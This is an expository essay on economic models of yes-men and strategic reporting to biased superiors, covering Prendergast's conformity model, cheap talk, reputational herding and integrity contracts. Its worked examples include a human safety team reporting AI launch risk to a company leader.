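# Economic models of yes-men and strategic reporting to biased superiors

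## Who knows, who decides and what each of them wants

Organizational economics studies who holds which facts within firms, agencies and other organizations, who has authority, and how pay and promotion affect behavior. Strategic reporting is one of its older problems. A superior (whoever decides or evaluates) relies on a subordinate who knows more about the matter, and the subordinate chooses what to report based on how they expect the superior to respond. A yes-man is a subordinate who shifts the report toward what the superior already believes.

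Few superiors say they want yes-men. When critics said the film director Cecil B. DeMille had only yes-men around him, he insisted in *Yes, Mr. DeMille* (1959) that "a yes man can do me great harm." The everyday explanation for why such superiors get yes-men anyway is psychological. In a talk published by Stanford eCorner (2010), the speaker described the "mum effect": people like the bearers of bad news less, so an ambitious subordinate flatters the boss and withholds bad news.

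Economists reach a similar outcome from weaker assumptions. Reports can hide what somebody in the organization knows even when the superior sincerely wants the truth and holds no grudge against messengers, and the subordinates are neither foolish nor dishonest by temperament. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, derived conformity from little more than a firm's need to motivate effort when it has only subjective evaluation, meaning the superior's opinion of the work rather than an objective measure. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, replied that a well-designed contract can get both effort and truth from the worker. Prendergast (1999), in *The Provision of Incentives in Firms*, a survey of the field, concluded that economists still knew little about how firms motivate people whose output is hard to measure, a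 group that includes most people who write risk assessments.

### Signals, priors and updating

In these models, a prior is what someone believes before the report arrives. A signal is private, imperfect information about the truth, such as a test result only the engineer has seen. Bayesian updating is the rule for combining the two. According to the entry *Bayes' Theorem* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the probability of a hypothesis given the data equals the probability of the data given the hypothesis, times the prior probability of the hypothesis, divided by the overall probability of the data.

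Suppose a plant manager thinks there is a 10% chance that a pump has a hidden crack. An engineer's scan flags 80% of cracked pumps, but also 20% of sound ones. Out of 1,000 such pumps, the scan would flag 80 of the 100 cracked ones and 180 of the 900 sound ones. The chance of a crack is therefore 80 in 260, or 31%, after a flag and 20 in 740, or 2.7%, after a clean scan.

A second manager starts from a prior of 2%, and the same flag raises it only to 7.5%. If both managers shut down any pump with more than a 20% chance of a crack, the first shuts this pump down and the second runs it, and neither has made a mistake in reasoning. Both might still welcome more testing. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, proved that, roughly, when two people hold different priors, each expects better evidence to pull the other toward his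 or her own view. Before anyone runs the scan, the 10% manager expects it to move his colleague from 2% to about 2.3% on average, and she expects it to move him from 10% to about 8.7%.

### Equilibrium, or how a report and its reading fit together

So far, the managers have seen the scan itself. More often, a superior sees a report about it, and the right conclusion then depends on the engineer's reporting habits. Here is what the 10% manager should believe under three habits, if he knows which one the engineer has.

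| Engineer's habit | Chance of a crack after a report of "flagged" | Chance of a crack after a report of "clean" |
|---|---|---|
| Reports every scan as it came out | 31% | 2.7% |
| Reports half of the clean scans as flagged | 14% | 2.7% |
| Reports half of the flagged scans as clean | 31% | 6.9% |

Exaggeration makes warnings less informative but leaves reassurances as reliable as before, and softening does the reverse. The manager in the table corrects for the engineer's habit, so he is never fooled on average, but he loses information. With a 20% cutoff, he would shut down every pump that an honest engineer reported as flagged. If the engineer inflates, the same report implies a risk of only 14%, so the manager runs the pump even when the scan did flag it.

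An equilibrium is a pair of habits, one for reporting and one for reading reports, in which neither side would gain by changing its habit alone. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, illustrate this with a company, Rayco, that can give a new hire, Sally, a demanding or an undemanding job. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, while Rayco considers the two equally likely. Rayco earns 1 if a high-ability Sally gets the demanding job, 3 if a low-ability Sally gets the undemanding one, and nothing from a mismatch. When Sally also prefers the job that suits her ability, she tells the truth, Rayco believes her, and Rayco earns 2 on average.

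Then the demanding job starts to pay better, so Sally wants it whatever her ability. It is now worth 2 to her, while the undemanding job is worth 1 if her ability is low and nothing if it is high. She would claim high ability either way, so Rayco learns nothing from the claim. It relies on its prior and gives her the undemanding job, which earns Rayco 1.5 on average, against 0.5 for the demanding one. A high-ability Sally gets nothing even when she tells the truth, because a low-ability Sally would make the same claim. Rayco's average has dropped from 2 to 1.5. Sally's average across the two abilities is 0.5, when honest reporting would have given her 1.5. She would gladly commit to honesty before learning her ability, but she has no way to do so. This largely explains how a well-meaning superior and a decent subordinate can both lose without either being able to fix the problem alone.

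Sally's claims are cheap talk, meaning that nobody can verify them and sending them doesn't directly affect her payoff. The outcome in which Rayco ignores her is a babbling equilibrium, where messages carry no information and the listener disregards them. Farrell and Rabin point out that babbling is always possible, even when the two sides want the same thing. If Rayco isn't listening, Sally has no reason to choose her words with care, and if she doesn't, Rayco is right not to listen. They regard that outcome as absurd between people who share a language and an interest. They also note that real people lie less than game theory implies they should, so the models probably overstate how often communication fails. When interests are neither fully aligned nor fully opposed, the speaker can send vague messages that the listener can partly trust. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied this case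 in their 1982 model, which most later work builds on.

Some reports contain what economists call hard evidence, which, unlike cheap talk, the subordinate can withhold but cannot fake. The engineer may hold the scan image, or a test that anyone can run again. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) reviews the theory of persuasion games, in which sellers choose which verifiable facts to give to buyers, and buyers draw conclusions from what is missing. Most safety reports combine hard evidence, such as a failed test, with a judgment of how much the failure matters, which is usually opinion.

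### Three ways a superior can be biased

A biased superior is one whose stakes, beliefs or earlier commitments favor one decision more than the organization's interest does.

- **Stakes:** the superior personally gains more from one option, as with a bonus that depends on a release.
- **Beliefs:** the superior holds a strong prior, so that evidence which would persuade someone else leaves her mind unchanged.
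- **Lock-in:** the superior has already announced, spent or promised something, and reversing is costly.

From the outside these can be impossible to tell apart. Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2014), in *Accept or Reject?*, model a yes-or-no decision about a project that is either good or bad. A person with access to the evidence accepts when the evidence is strong enough, where strength means how many times likelier that evidence is if the project is good than if it is bad. The required strength is

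(1 − p)/p × L/(G + g),

where p is the prior probability that the project is good, L the loss from accepting a bad one, G the shared gain from accepting a good one, and g any private gain on top. With even odds, G and L both equal to 1 and no private gain, the required strength is 1: any evidence that leans toward "good" will do. Give the person a private gain of 1 and the requirement falls to one half, so that she accepts even on evidence that points mildly the other way. Take the private gain away and raise her prior from one half to two thirds, and the requirement is again one half. The published model has no cost of backing out, but it is easy to add one, and a charge of one third for rejecting brings the requirement to one half as well.

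In Garfagnini and colleagues' examples, the adviser has the private gain: a loan officer whose pay depends on completed loans, or a division manager who benefits when headquarters funds the project. The arithmetic is the same when the decision-maker has the private gain instead.

### A launch decision

A company is about to launch an AI system. Its safety team tests the system and learns r, the probability that a launch would do serious harm. The leader, who decides whether to launch, does not see r. She knows only that r is uniform between 0 and 1, so every value in that range is equally likely and her best guess, before she hears anything, is 0.5.

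The team and the leader each have a launch threshold, the expected risk above which they would stop the launch. The team's threshold is 0.2, which means it treats serious harm as four times as bad as a successful launch is good, because the expected gain and loss cancel out at a risk of one in five. The leader's threshold is higher, at 0.2 + b, where b is the preference gap, the distance between the decisions the subordinate and the superior want given the same facts.

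If r is below 0.2, the team and the leader both want to launch. If r is above 0.2 + b, both want to stop. They disagree only when r falls in between, which happens with probability b because r is uniform. If the leader's threshold is 0.6, for example, they disagree in 40% of cases. They agree more often than not in this example, but the leader still knows the team is more cautious than she is when she reads its report.

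With no report, the leader's best guess is 0.5. If her threshold is below that, she stops by default and launches only if she gets good news. If it is above 0.5, she launches by default, and the team has to persuade her to stop. A leader committed to launching is in this second position, which is harder for a safety team.

The set-up assumes that the team learns r exactly, which real teams never do. It also treats the leader's optimism as a higher threshold. This is a convenience, because a leader whose beliefs differed from the team's would not start from a uniform prior. Nor does the example establish that 0.2 is the right place to stop. The gap b measures only disagreement, so an overcautious team produces the same b as a reckless leader.

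### Four distortions

Suppose the leader's threshold is 0.6 and the team finds that r is 0.45. The team would stop, but the leader would launch if she knew what the team knows. An honest report is "0.45", and the leader can fail to get one in four ways.

The team may conform. It senses that the leader thinks the risk is small, and it writes 0.25 because she will judge its competence or loyalty by how sensible the number looks to her. It may exaggerate and write 0.7, hoping to push her over her threshold. It may withhold evidence, handing over only some of its genuine test results. Or it may not look. If nobody runs the test that would have revealed r, the team can truthfully say that it has found no serious problem.

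The models disagree mainly about which way the reported number is distorted, because conforming and exaggerating move it in opposite directions. A leader who reads "0.45" should revise it upward if she suspects a yes-man and downward if she suspects an alarmist. Withholding can also distort the report either way. A team that only wants to prevent the launch would leave out the reassuring results, so if the alarming ones are missing, the team has some other motive, such as a bonus that depends on shipping.

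The four distortions should leave different traces. Where people conform, reports follow the superior's opinion, so a new superior gets different numbers even though the facts haven't changed. Exaggeration produces more warnings than there are real problems, and superiors learn to discount them. Withholding produces reports that contain only true statements but omit some of the results in the test log. When people avoid looking, the only trace is a test that nobody scheduled, and a reader of reports may be most likely to miss this distortion. Swank (2018) models an executive who wants to inform a decision-maker inside the firm but is also tempted to overstate an opportunity's value to outsiders. In that model, the temptation reduces how much the executive finds out but distorts what the executive says only slightly, if at all.

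In *Conformity Traps and the Formation of Independent Judgment*, a theoretical preprint, Galindo-Silva (2026) describes groups in which members who question a routine look like opponents whenever few others question it. Some members stop maintaining their own judgment, so they have no opinion to withhold when the routine fails. Galindo-Silva argues that an observer cannot work out how much judgment never formed, how much people keep private and how much the fear of disapproval suppresses if the observer sees the group under only one degree of exposure and does not know how much conduct goes unrecorded or how much of it comes from habitual opponents.

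## Agreeing with the boss because the boss judges the work

The launch example depended on a difference in preferences between the safety team and the leader. A subordinate may shade a report even when his preferences match the boss's. In Prendergast's model of yes-men, the worker has no stake in what the firm decides, and the boss wants an accurate answer from him. He still shifts his report toward her opinion, because his pay depends on her assessment of his work and she has only that opinion to judge it by.

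### How paying for effort becomes paying for agreement

The economist Robin Hanson explains the model plainly in *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. A boss needs to estimate a number, such as the best value for a design parameter. A worker can study the question and get a signal of the right answer, which is more accurate the harder he works. The boss also has a signal, but a less accurate one.

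Careful work is tiring, and the boss can't see how much effort the worker makes, so a flat wage gives the worker no reason to try. She would like to pay him for being right, but the only evidence anyone will ever have about the right answer is his signal and hers. All she can do is compare his report with her own view and pay him more when they are close.

It is sensible for the boss to judge a worker by how close his findings are to her own. Both sets of findings track the truth, so a careful worker's will tend to be closer to hers than a careless worker's. The comparison would also keep the worker honest if he had no idea what she thought, because his best guess of her view would then be his best guess of the truth.

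The problem arises when the worker has some idea of the manager's view, perhaps because she frowned at a number in a meeting. He can now predict her signal better by combining his own findings with this impression, and he earns more if he reports the combination. Jean-Etienne de Bettignies and Jan Zabojnik, whose own model is closely related, write in *Information Sharing and Incentives in Organizations* (2013) that Prendergast is mainly interested in this incentive for the worker to bias his report toward the manager's estimate.

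Only the boss's private impression distorts the worker's report. A belief the boss and worker both held from the start, such as an industry rule of thumb, would affect an honest estimate in the same way.

### An example with numbers

Suppose the boss needs to know how many weeks a project will take. The prior is flat, meaning every answer is equally likely at the outset, so all the information comes from the signals. The worker's signal has an error variance (average squared error) of 1, so he is typically off by about one week. The boss's signal has an error variance of 4, so she is typically off by about two. The worker's impression of the boss's view has an error variance of 5. The three errors are independent.

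The worker wants to predict the boss's signal. His own finding can differ from it because of his error or hers, so as a prediction of her signal it has a variance of 1 + 4 = 5. His impression of her signal also has a variance of 5. The two are equally good guides, so his best prediction is their average. If he estimates 13 weeks and senses that she has 11 in mind, he reports 12.

Her own estimate is actually 10 weeks. She knows that half of any report is his impression of her view, so she doubles the 12 and subtracts her 10, which gives 14. This would match the result of his analysis if he had read her view perfectly, but he was off by one week. In general, the corrected figure contains the error in his analysis (variance 1) plus the error in his impression (variance 5), for a total variance of 6.

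To combine two independent estimates, add the reciprocals of their variances and take the reciprocal of the sum:

- With the conforming report, 1/4 + 1/6 = 5/12, so her remaining variance is 12/5 = 2.4.
- With an honest report, 1/4 + 1/1 = 5/4, so it would be 4/5 = 0.8.
- With no report, it stays at 4.

The conforming report reduces her variance by 1.6, half as much as the 3.2 an honest report would have. Even after she subtracts her own opinion from what he tells her, his mistakes about that opinion remain.

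A boss who suspected nothing would reach the same estimate as a suspicious one. She would give the report a weight of 80% and her own view 20%, because she thinks the report is four times as accurate, and arrive at 11.6 weeks. The suspicious boss gives 40% to the corrected figure of 14 and 60% to her own 10, which is also 11.6. The two estimates match whatever the variances are, as long as the worker reports his best prediction of her view. But the unsuspecting boss is overconfident, because she believes that her remaining variance is 0.8 when it is 2.4. The conforming worker's report is also closer to her view than an honest worker's would be, with an average squared gap of 2.5 instead of 5. She may take this agreement as confirmation, even though the report gives her less information than an honest one would.

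The worker's impression of the boss's view also weakens his reason to work carefully. Suppose careless work would leave his own signal with a variance of 9. If he couldn't guess the boss's view, careful work would shrink the average squared gap by 8, from 13 to 5. Because he can rely on his impression, careful work shrinks it by only 1.1, from 3.6 to 2.5. To get the same effort from him, the boss has to make his pay about seven times as sensitive to the gap.

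The worker might do better to study the boss instead. If he stays careless about the project but sharpens his impression of her view from a variance of 5 to a variance of 1, the average squared gap drops from 3.6 to 0.9, more than twice the reduction he would get from careful work. Hanson stresses this second loss. The pay scheme can richly reward the worker for finding out what the boss or his colleagues think, but that effort is wasted for a boss who wants a good estimate.

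### No vanity, flattery or reputation

The worker reports 12 because a report of 13 would on average be further from the boss's view and earn him less. He would do so even if he knew that she dislikes yes-men. The example doesn't depend on vanity or flattery. She doesn't enjoy hearing 12 and would rather have heard 13, and he gains nothing from her affection. Telling him that she welcomes disagreement changes nothing unless she also changes how she evaluates him.

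Prendergast's worker conforms to earn the reward for the current piece of work and has nothing to prove about his talent. Readers also mistake the model for one about career concerns, in which people want to look able or loyal because their later pay and jobs depend on it. The difference matters because wanting to look talented can lead people to disagree instead. In Kim and Ryu's model in *Yes-Men and No-Men*, some people defy instructions to make others believe they are able. One commenter on Hanson's post reported something similar from past workplaces, where disagreeing with management was more fashionable than agreeing.

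Retellings of Prendergast's model often change its mechanism. *Dysmemic Pressure* (McEntire, 2024), a paper on why organizations deceive themselves, presents it as an explanation of how subordinates systematically deceive executives. In McEntire's version, a subordinate with unwelcome findings fears that the boss will doubt his competence, or will audit his reasoning and so reduce his political capital. Because audits are expensive, bosses rely on what they already believe, and subordinates match their reports to those beliefs.

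All of this may happen in real firms, but the fear of looking incompetent is a career concern, whereas Prendergast derives conformity from the need to motivate effort. The retelling also makes the outcome bleaker than it is in the model. The worker in the example moves only halfway toward his boss's view, so the boss still learns something from his report and can correct for his habit. McEntire blames "a poorly designed incentive structure," but Prendergast's firm chooses the best pay scheme it can and still gets yes-men.

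### Weak incentive pay and decisions at the top

If rewards for effort produce conformity, a firm can restore honesty by dropping the rewards, and Prendergast shows that this may be its best choice. A common explanation for weak incentive pay is that workers dislike risk, so a firm has to compensate them when their pay depends partly on luck. Prendergast's result holds even for risk-neutral workers, who care only about their average pay.

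A firm can reasonably prefer a somewhat careless but honest worker on flat pay to a diligent yes-man on incentive pay. In the example, the yes-man's report, once the boss had corrected it, was worth as much to her as an honest one with an error variance of 6, and it left her with a variance of 2.4. If a worker on a flat wage does a passable job out of habit or professional pride, and his honest signal has a variance of 4, she ends up with a variance of 2, which is better. If he slacked off until his variance reached 9, she would end up with 2.8, and incentive pay would give her the better information, though she would also have to pay for it.

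Reducing the bonus without abolishing it wouldn't make the worker in the example more honest, because his best prediction of the boss's view is the same whether ten dollars or ten thousand depend on it. It would help with a worker who dislikes misreporting. Farrell and Rabin remark that people lie less than game theory implies, which suggests that many workers do dislike it. If that dislike moves his report halfway back to his own finding, his impression of the boss's view gets a weight of a quarter instead of a half, and the boss's remaining variance is 1.12. A smaller bonus would move the report closer to his finding, but it would also give him less reason to work.

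Prendergast's other main result is that conformity is likely to make decision-making more centralized. The example suggests one reason. Suppose that, given the wages and delay involved, asking the worker is worthwhile only if his report reduces the boss's variance by more than 2. Then she should ask an honest worker, whose report reduces it by 3.2, but not a yes-man, whose report reduces it by 1.6. She may have stopped asking because the pay scheme made the answers less informative, but to her staff she will look like someone who doesn't listen.

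A weak link between pay and performance doesn't by itself show that a firm is worried about yes-men. *Favoritism in Organizations* (Prendergast and Topel, 1993) predicts the same weak link because subjective evaluation also lets supervisors favor the people they like. Favoritism weakens incentives and puts the wrong people in jobs. Firms respond by making pay less sensitive to performance, attaching wages to jobs, and allocating rewards through bureaucratic procedures that everyone knows are inefficient once the facts are in.

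One alternative is to monitor the supervisors, but Prendergast and Topel argue that this creates yes-men, among other problems. If a senior manager checks a supervisor's ratings against her own impression of the staff, the supervisor has a reason to guess her impression and rate the staff to match.

In *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"* (2001), Walter Block argues that firms that rely on yes-men lose money and tend to go bankrupt, so the real problem lies in government, which lacks this feedback. Competition should punish a firm that tolerates more conformity than it must. But the firm in Prendergast's model has already chosen the best contract available, and any rival whose work is equally hard to measure faces the same choice. Block would have a stronger case if a better contract existed and some firms had failed to adopt it.

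### Integrity contracts

Ewerhart and Schmitz claim that a better contract exists, which they call an integrity contract. It leads the worker to make an effort and report truthfully, so the firm reaches what economists call the first best, the outcome it would get if it could observe the worker's effort and findings directly.

The numbers above illustrate how this is possible, using a simple contract made up for the example, not taken from their paper. The worker knows both his finding and his impression of the boss's view, but the boss has asked him for a single number. He reports a mixture of the two because that earns him the most. Suppose she asks for both instead.

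1. Before the worker reports, the boss writes down her own estimate, 10, and seals it.
2. The worker reports his finding, 13, and separately his impression of her view, 11.
3. The firm averages the two to get 12 and pays him according to how close 12 comes to the sealed 10.
4. The boss ignores the 11 and combines the 13 with her own estimate.

The worker's pay and incentive to work are the same as when he reported 12. But he no longer needs to shade his finding, because the formula already gives him credit for what he knows about the boss. She gets his real finding, and her remaining variance is 0.8.

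For this to work, the worker must be able to put a number on his impression of his boss's view and keep it separate from what he found. Someone who has worked for the same boss for ten years may not be able to tell her opinion from his own. Many people would also hesitate to write that they think the boss has 11 in mind and is wrong.

The firm also has to know how accurate each number is. Suppose the worker's impression of the boss's view is much more accurate than the firm assumes, with a variance of 1 instead of 5. His best prediction of her view then gives five sixths of the weight to his impression and comes to about 11.3. The formula still takes a simple average, so he has to misreport one of the two numbers to make the average match his prediction. He might report a finding of 11.7, which would make him a yes-man again.

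Even the right formula gives the worker no positive reason to be truthful. Reporting 12 and 12 earns him the same as reporting 13 and 11, because the average is the same. In this example, no payment based only on his reports and the boss's estimate could break the tie, since workers holding either pair of numbers would have the same expectations about her estimate. A mild preference for honesty is enough to make him report truthfully. But he could misreport if he mildly wanted the project approved, and he would then have a preference gap, which Prendergast's model leaves out.

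The contract also puts more strain on the firm's finances. Because the worker can rely on his impression, he will work hard only if small differences in accuracy change his pay a lot. The firm can offset this by lowering his base wage, but only if he doesn't mind the risk and can afford a bad result. The boss also must not change the sealed number after she reads the report, whether to save money or to reward a favorite.

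Still, the reply by Ewerhart and Schmitz narrows Prendergast's argument. Subjective evaluation forces a choice between effort and honesty only when firms can't write or enforce the contracts that would avoid it. A firm that asks for one recommendation and judges it subjectively can't write or enforce such contracts.

### Bosses who announce their views

Hanson calls the model insightful but thinks it misses a key feature of real yes-men. If workers conform by using what they know about the boss's opinion, the boss should hide her opinion until the last possible moment. If teamwork had no benefits, she should also stop workers from comparing estimates. Real bosses with yes-men tend instead to make their opinions clear and encourage their subordinates to talk to each other.

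The table below shows the size of this loss in the example. The worker's impression gets more accurate with each row, while everything else stays fixed. The third column assumes that he works carefully. The last column shows how much careful work, compared with careless work, reduces the average squared gap that determines his pay.

| Error variance of the worker's impression | Weight he puts on it | Boss's remaining variance | Worker's gain from careful work |
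|---|---|---|---|
| No impression at all | 0% | 0.8 | 8 |
| 25 | 17% | 1.3 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 83% | 3.5 | 0.1 |
| 0 (she has told him) | 100% | 4 | 0 |

If a boss states her view first, the worker reports the same view back to her. She learns nothing, and the worker has no reason to look into the question.

A manager may have good reasons to share her views anyway. De Bettignies and Zabojnik study a manager who decides whether to tell a worker what she knows before he starts his research. The worker benefits if the project goes ahead, which happens only if the manager's final estimate is close enough to the truth. This gives him no reason to echo her, so the model isolates the effect of sharing on his effort.

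When the manager shares her information, the work gets easier, because the worker doesn't spend time rediscovering what she knows or exploring dead ends. But he may also feel less need to work, since a project that already rests on good information depends less on what he adds. The manager should share if the first effect is large enough, but if it is small, she may do better to hide her information and pretend to have none.

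Workers learn to expect managers to pretend they know nothing, so when a manager truly knows nothing and says so, the worker suspects she is holding something back and puts in less effort than he would if he believed her. De Bettignies and Zabojnik show that a manager who could commit in advance would promise to share information more often than she does when she decides case by case. They give the example of "open book" management, in which a firm shows employees its detailed financial records.

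They also find that a manager with more precise information should share it less, because the worker would rely on it more. A manager who shares will rubber-stamp the worker's report more often, but this doesn't always give the worker more influence. If sharing makes him work less, his own opinion counts for less in the final decision.

So some bosses may speak first to save everyone time, and accept some conformity in exchange. This explanation fits a boss who shares what she already knows about a problem better than one who makes clear which answer she expects, since revealing the expected answer does little to direct anyone's research.

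Hanson offers two explanations for why a boss lets her subordinates know what she thinks. One is that bosses need to signal dominance and show that their subordinates cooperate fully. The other is that most bosses have bosses of their own, who judge them in the same way, by comparing their opinions with those of the people around them. If a manager's view differs greatly from what all her subordinates think, her superiors may conclude that she is incompetent. She protects herself by making sure her subordinates know her view.

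A manager can't demand agreement too openly, because that would also make her look incompetent. In Hanson's account, she therefore pretends to want independent opinions while quietly suppressing dissent. Her own boss could probably find this out easily. But he may have hired or promoted her, and he also has a boss, so exposing her would reflect badly on him. Chief executives are in a similar position, because they have to impress investors, customers and suppliers.

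This explanation applies Prendergast's mechanism one level up, so the manager is rewarded when her subordinates agree with her. If her own boss knows that she announced her view first, he should give the agreement no weight, since her subordinates would have repeated anything she said. The explanation therefore works only if he can't tell whether they formed their opinions independently, or would rather not know. Hanson argues that the boss would rather not know, but offers no worked-out model or data.

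The objection leaves the worker's side of Prendergast's theory intact. Anyone whose pay depends on agreeing with a superior, and who can guess her opinion, has a reason to report something closer to it, and that reason gets stronger the more she reveals. The theory is less complete about the superior, because it assumes she just wants the best estimate. That assumption fits a boss who tries to keep her opinion to herself but reveals it by accident. Advice to speak last should help her, but it will do little for a manager whose own boss rewards her for having a team that agrees with her.

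## Agreeing with the boss to look competent or loyal

Career concerns, the wish to look able or loyal, can produce yes-men even without the pay scheme in Prendergast's model. Subordinates can agree with a belief the whole company already shares, so the boss doesn't need a private opinion for them to guess.

*Managerial Incentive Problems* (Holmstrom, 1999) gave the standard account of career concerns, and *Rating Multiple Agents with Career Concerns* (Yildirim, 2026) uses a two-period version of it. A worker's first-period output is the sum of his talent, effort and luck. Employers see only the total, and they offer a second-period wage equal to the talent they expect him to have. He therefore works hard in the first period to look talented. Employers know this and subtract the effort they think he made, so they are not misled. He works hard anyway because if he slacked off, they would still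 subtract the effort they expected and underrate him.

In this case, the worker's concern for his career motivates him as a bonus would, but it can also do harm. According to *Managerial Incentive Problems*, the result depends on how well the worker's interest in his reputation matches the firm's interest in its profits. These interests often conflict when the job is to give advice, because an adviser who wants to look well informed may not want to say what he found.

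### Warning of an unlikely danger

Suppose a simpler case than the earlier launch example, in which a system is either dangerous or safe and everyone at the company initially thinks there is a 20% chance that it is dangerous. A tester examines the system and reports "dangerous" or "safe" to the leader. Half of all testers are experts, who are always right, and half are guessers, who are right half the time. Neither the tester nor the leader knows which kind he is. The tester cares only about how likely the leader thinks he is to be an expert.

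His test result is right 75% of the time. An honest warning would raise the leader's estimate of the danger from 20% to 43%, and an honest "safe" would lower it to 8%.

Suppose first that she expects honesty and never learns the truth. An expert would say "safe" 80% of the time and a guesser 50% of the time, so a tester who says "safe" has a 0.8/1.3 = 0.615 chance of being an expert. An expert would say "dangerous" 20% of the time and a guesser 50%, so a tester who warns has only a 0.2/0.7 = 0.286 chance. When danger is rare, guessers warn more often than experts, so the tester looks more competent if he says "safe," whatever he found.

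If the boss later learns the truth, the tester has more reason to report honestly, but not enough. A tester who turns out to be right has a 2/3 chance of being an expert, and one who turns out to be wrong is certainly a guesser. When his test indicates danger, the tester believes there is a 43% chance of danger, so "safe" is still more likely to be right. He expects a reputation of 0.57 × 2/3 = 0.381 from saying "safe" and 0.43 × 2/3 = 0.286 from an honest warning.

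The leader can work this out too, so she ignores what he says and her estimate stays at 20%. If she stops launches above a 30% risk, honest reports would have led her to launch a dangerous system in 5% of cases, but also to stop a safe one in 20%. Without them, she always launches, and the system is dangerous in 20% of cases.

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, give the general condition for this two-signal case. When the truth comes out later, testers are honest if the prior lies between

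(1 − t)/2 and (1 + t)/2,

where t is the average chance that a tester's result reflects real knowledge instead of a coin flip. Here t is one half, so the range runs from 25% to 75%. Below 25%, testers hide warnings, and above 75% they hide good news. If the truth never comes out, an honest warning needs a prior danger of at least 50%.

A better reputation makes honesty easier. If the leader thought the tester had an 80% chance of being an expert, the range would widen to between 10% and 90%, and he would be willing to warn her about a danger with a prior of 20%. An established tester may therefore report a result that a new one would not.

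Real test results also vary in strength. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that when signals are continuous, full honesty is almost never an equilibrium. In their main examples, experts shade their reports toward the answer everyone expected because they worry that an extreme report will look like a mistake. Their companion article, *Professional advice* (2006), finds that in a version of the model, experts can send at most two different messages in equilibrium, so they can say which way the evidence points but not how strongly.

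### When one tester speaks after another

Asking more people may not help, because they may copy one another. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) describes managers who ignore what they know and copy other managers' investments to protect their reputations.

Suppose the prior danger is 40%, which is high enough for the first tester to be honest, and the truth will come out eventually. If he says "safe," the estimated danger drops to 18%. The second tester now faces a prior below 25%, so he says "safe" too, whatever he found. He privately puts the danger at 40% if his own test indicated danger and at 7% if it indicated safety, but the leader learns nothing from his report.

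If the first tester had said "dangerous," the estimate would have risen to 67%, and the second would still have reported honestly. But after one early "safe," later reports add no information. In *Professional advice*, a longer sequence of experts also eventually stops producing information, before anyone knows the truth for certain.

Scharfstein and Stein argued that this kind of herding requires able managers to have more similar information than other managers do, so that agreeing with a colleague is itself a sign of ability. Ottaviani and Sørensen replied in a comment that herding doesn't require this, except in special cases. For example, the two testers above herd even though their errors are independent.

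### Warnings that nobody can prove right

If a warning stops a launch, nobody finds out whether the warning was right. In the example, though, that isn't why testers keep quiet. The table shows what a tester expects if his test result is "dangerous" and the prior probability of danger is 20%.

| When the truth comes out | Expected reputation from saying "safe" | Expected reputation from saying "dangerous" | Prior danger at which testers are honest |
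|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.615 | 0.286 | 50% only |
| Always | 0.381 | 0.286 | 25% to 75% |
| Only if the launch goes ahead | 0.381 | 0.286 | 25% to 50% |

If a warning stops the launch, the tester's reputation is certain to be 0.286. If the truth came out anyway, it would have a 43% chance of being 2/3 and a 57% chance of being zero, which also averages 0.286. Stopping the launch removes this uncertainty but doesn't change the average, because the leader's opinion of him already allows for the chance that he is right.

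If the launch never happens, nobody can expose a false alarm. A tester whose result was "safe" therefore starts raising false alarms once the prior probability of danger passes 50% instead of 75%.

A risk-averse tester cares about the spread of his possible reputations, which makes him more willing to warn. Suppose he values a reputation at its square root, so an increase matters less the higher his reputation already is. A warning that stops the launch is then worth 0.53 to him and saying "safe" is worth 0.47, so he warns honestly. If the truth would come out either way, the warning is worth only 0.35, and he says "safe."

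Other models also find that risk-averse experts avoid tests of their ability. In Davies (2022), *Why do experts give simple advice?*, an expert can leave out the details that would reveal his competence, but he does so only if his payoff is concave in his reputation. In Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), *Endogenous Vindication*, a project needs an expert's certificate to go ahead, and an expert who fears for his future wages can avoid judgment by withholding it. If his career payoff is linear or convex, he never withholds a certificate that a client would use.

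Lukyanov and Vlasova also find that experts may issue fewer certificates when a project becomes easier to carry out. Clients then work harder, so a failure is harder to blame on poor execution and reflects more on the expert. *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (2025) adds that experts with better reputations may demand stronger evidence before recommending a risky option, because a failure would reveal more about them than a success would. All of these experts are too slow to approve things, whereas people usually worry that a yes-man will approve too readily.

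In at least two cases, a tester may keep quiet about a danger because his warning would not be proved right. In both, suppose the prior probability of danger is 30%, so he would warn honestly if the truth always came out.

In one case, the leader promotes a tester only if she thinks he is more likely than not to be an expert. If the truth comes out, he has a 56% chance of promotion after an honest warning and a 44% chance after saying "safe". If his warning stops the launch, she still puts the probability that he is an expert at 0.375, so she does not promote him.

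In the other case, the leader is biased and thinks the chance of danger is only 5%. If he warns her, his reputation with her is 0.091, and without a launch she never learns that she was wrong. If the truth did come out, his expected reputation would be 0.375 after a warning and 0.29 after saying "safe." But a leader this confident will often launch despite the warning, and the truth may then come out. The problem is worst when company rules require her to stop, or when the harm is slow or hard to trace.

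### Looking loyal

*Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) models an adviser who wants exactly what the decision-maker wants. The decision-maker, however, suspects that the adviser might be biased toward one of the options. This gives the adviser a reason to lie to protect her reputation, and if she cares enough about it, she conveys no information at all.

Suppose now that every tester's results are perfect, so ability is no longer in question, and the prior chance that a system is dangerous is again 20%. The leader thinks there is a 90% chance that the tester shares her goals and a 10% chance that he opposes the company's plans and calls every system dangerous. If testers who share her goals report honestly, a warning lowers her estimate of the chance that he does from 90% to 64%, and a report of "safe" raises it to 100%.

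Being right helps him less when the leader is judging his loyalty than when the leader is judging his ability. In the earlier example, a correct warning earned as much credit as a correct report of "safe". Here, a disaster that confirms his warning only brings the leader's confidence in his loyalty back to 90%, because an opponent would have given the same warning.

A well-meaning tester also wants to prevent the disaster, so he will speak up if that matters more to him than his reputation. But he may hide a modest danger now so that the leader will believe him about a worse one later. If half of the well-meaning testers who find a danger hide it, a warning lowers the chance that the tester giving it is well-meaning to 47%, which gives the rest more reason to keep quiet.

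It can also work in reverse. If well-meaning testers honestly reported danger in half of all systems, a warning would lower the figure only to 82%. Galindo-Silva similarly concludes that the same desire for approval can sustain either a culture in which groups question their routines or one in which they don't.

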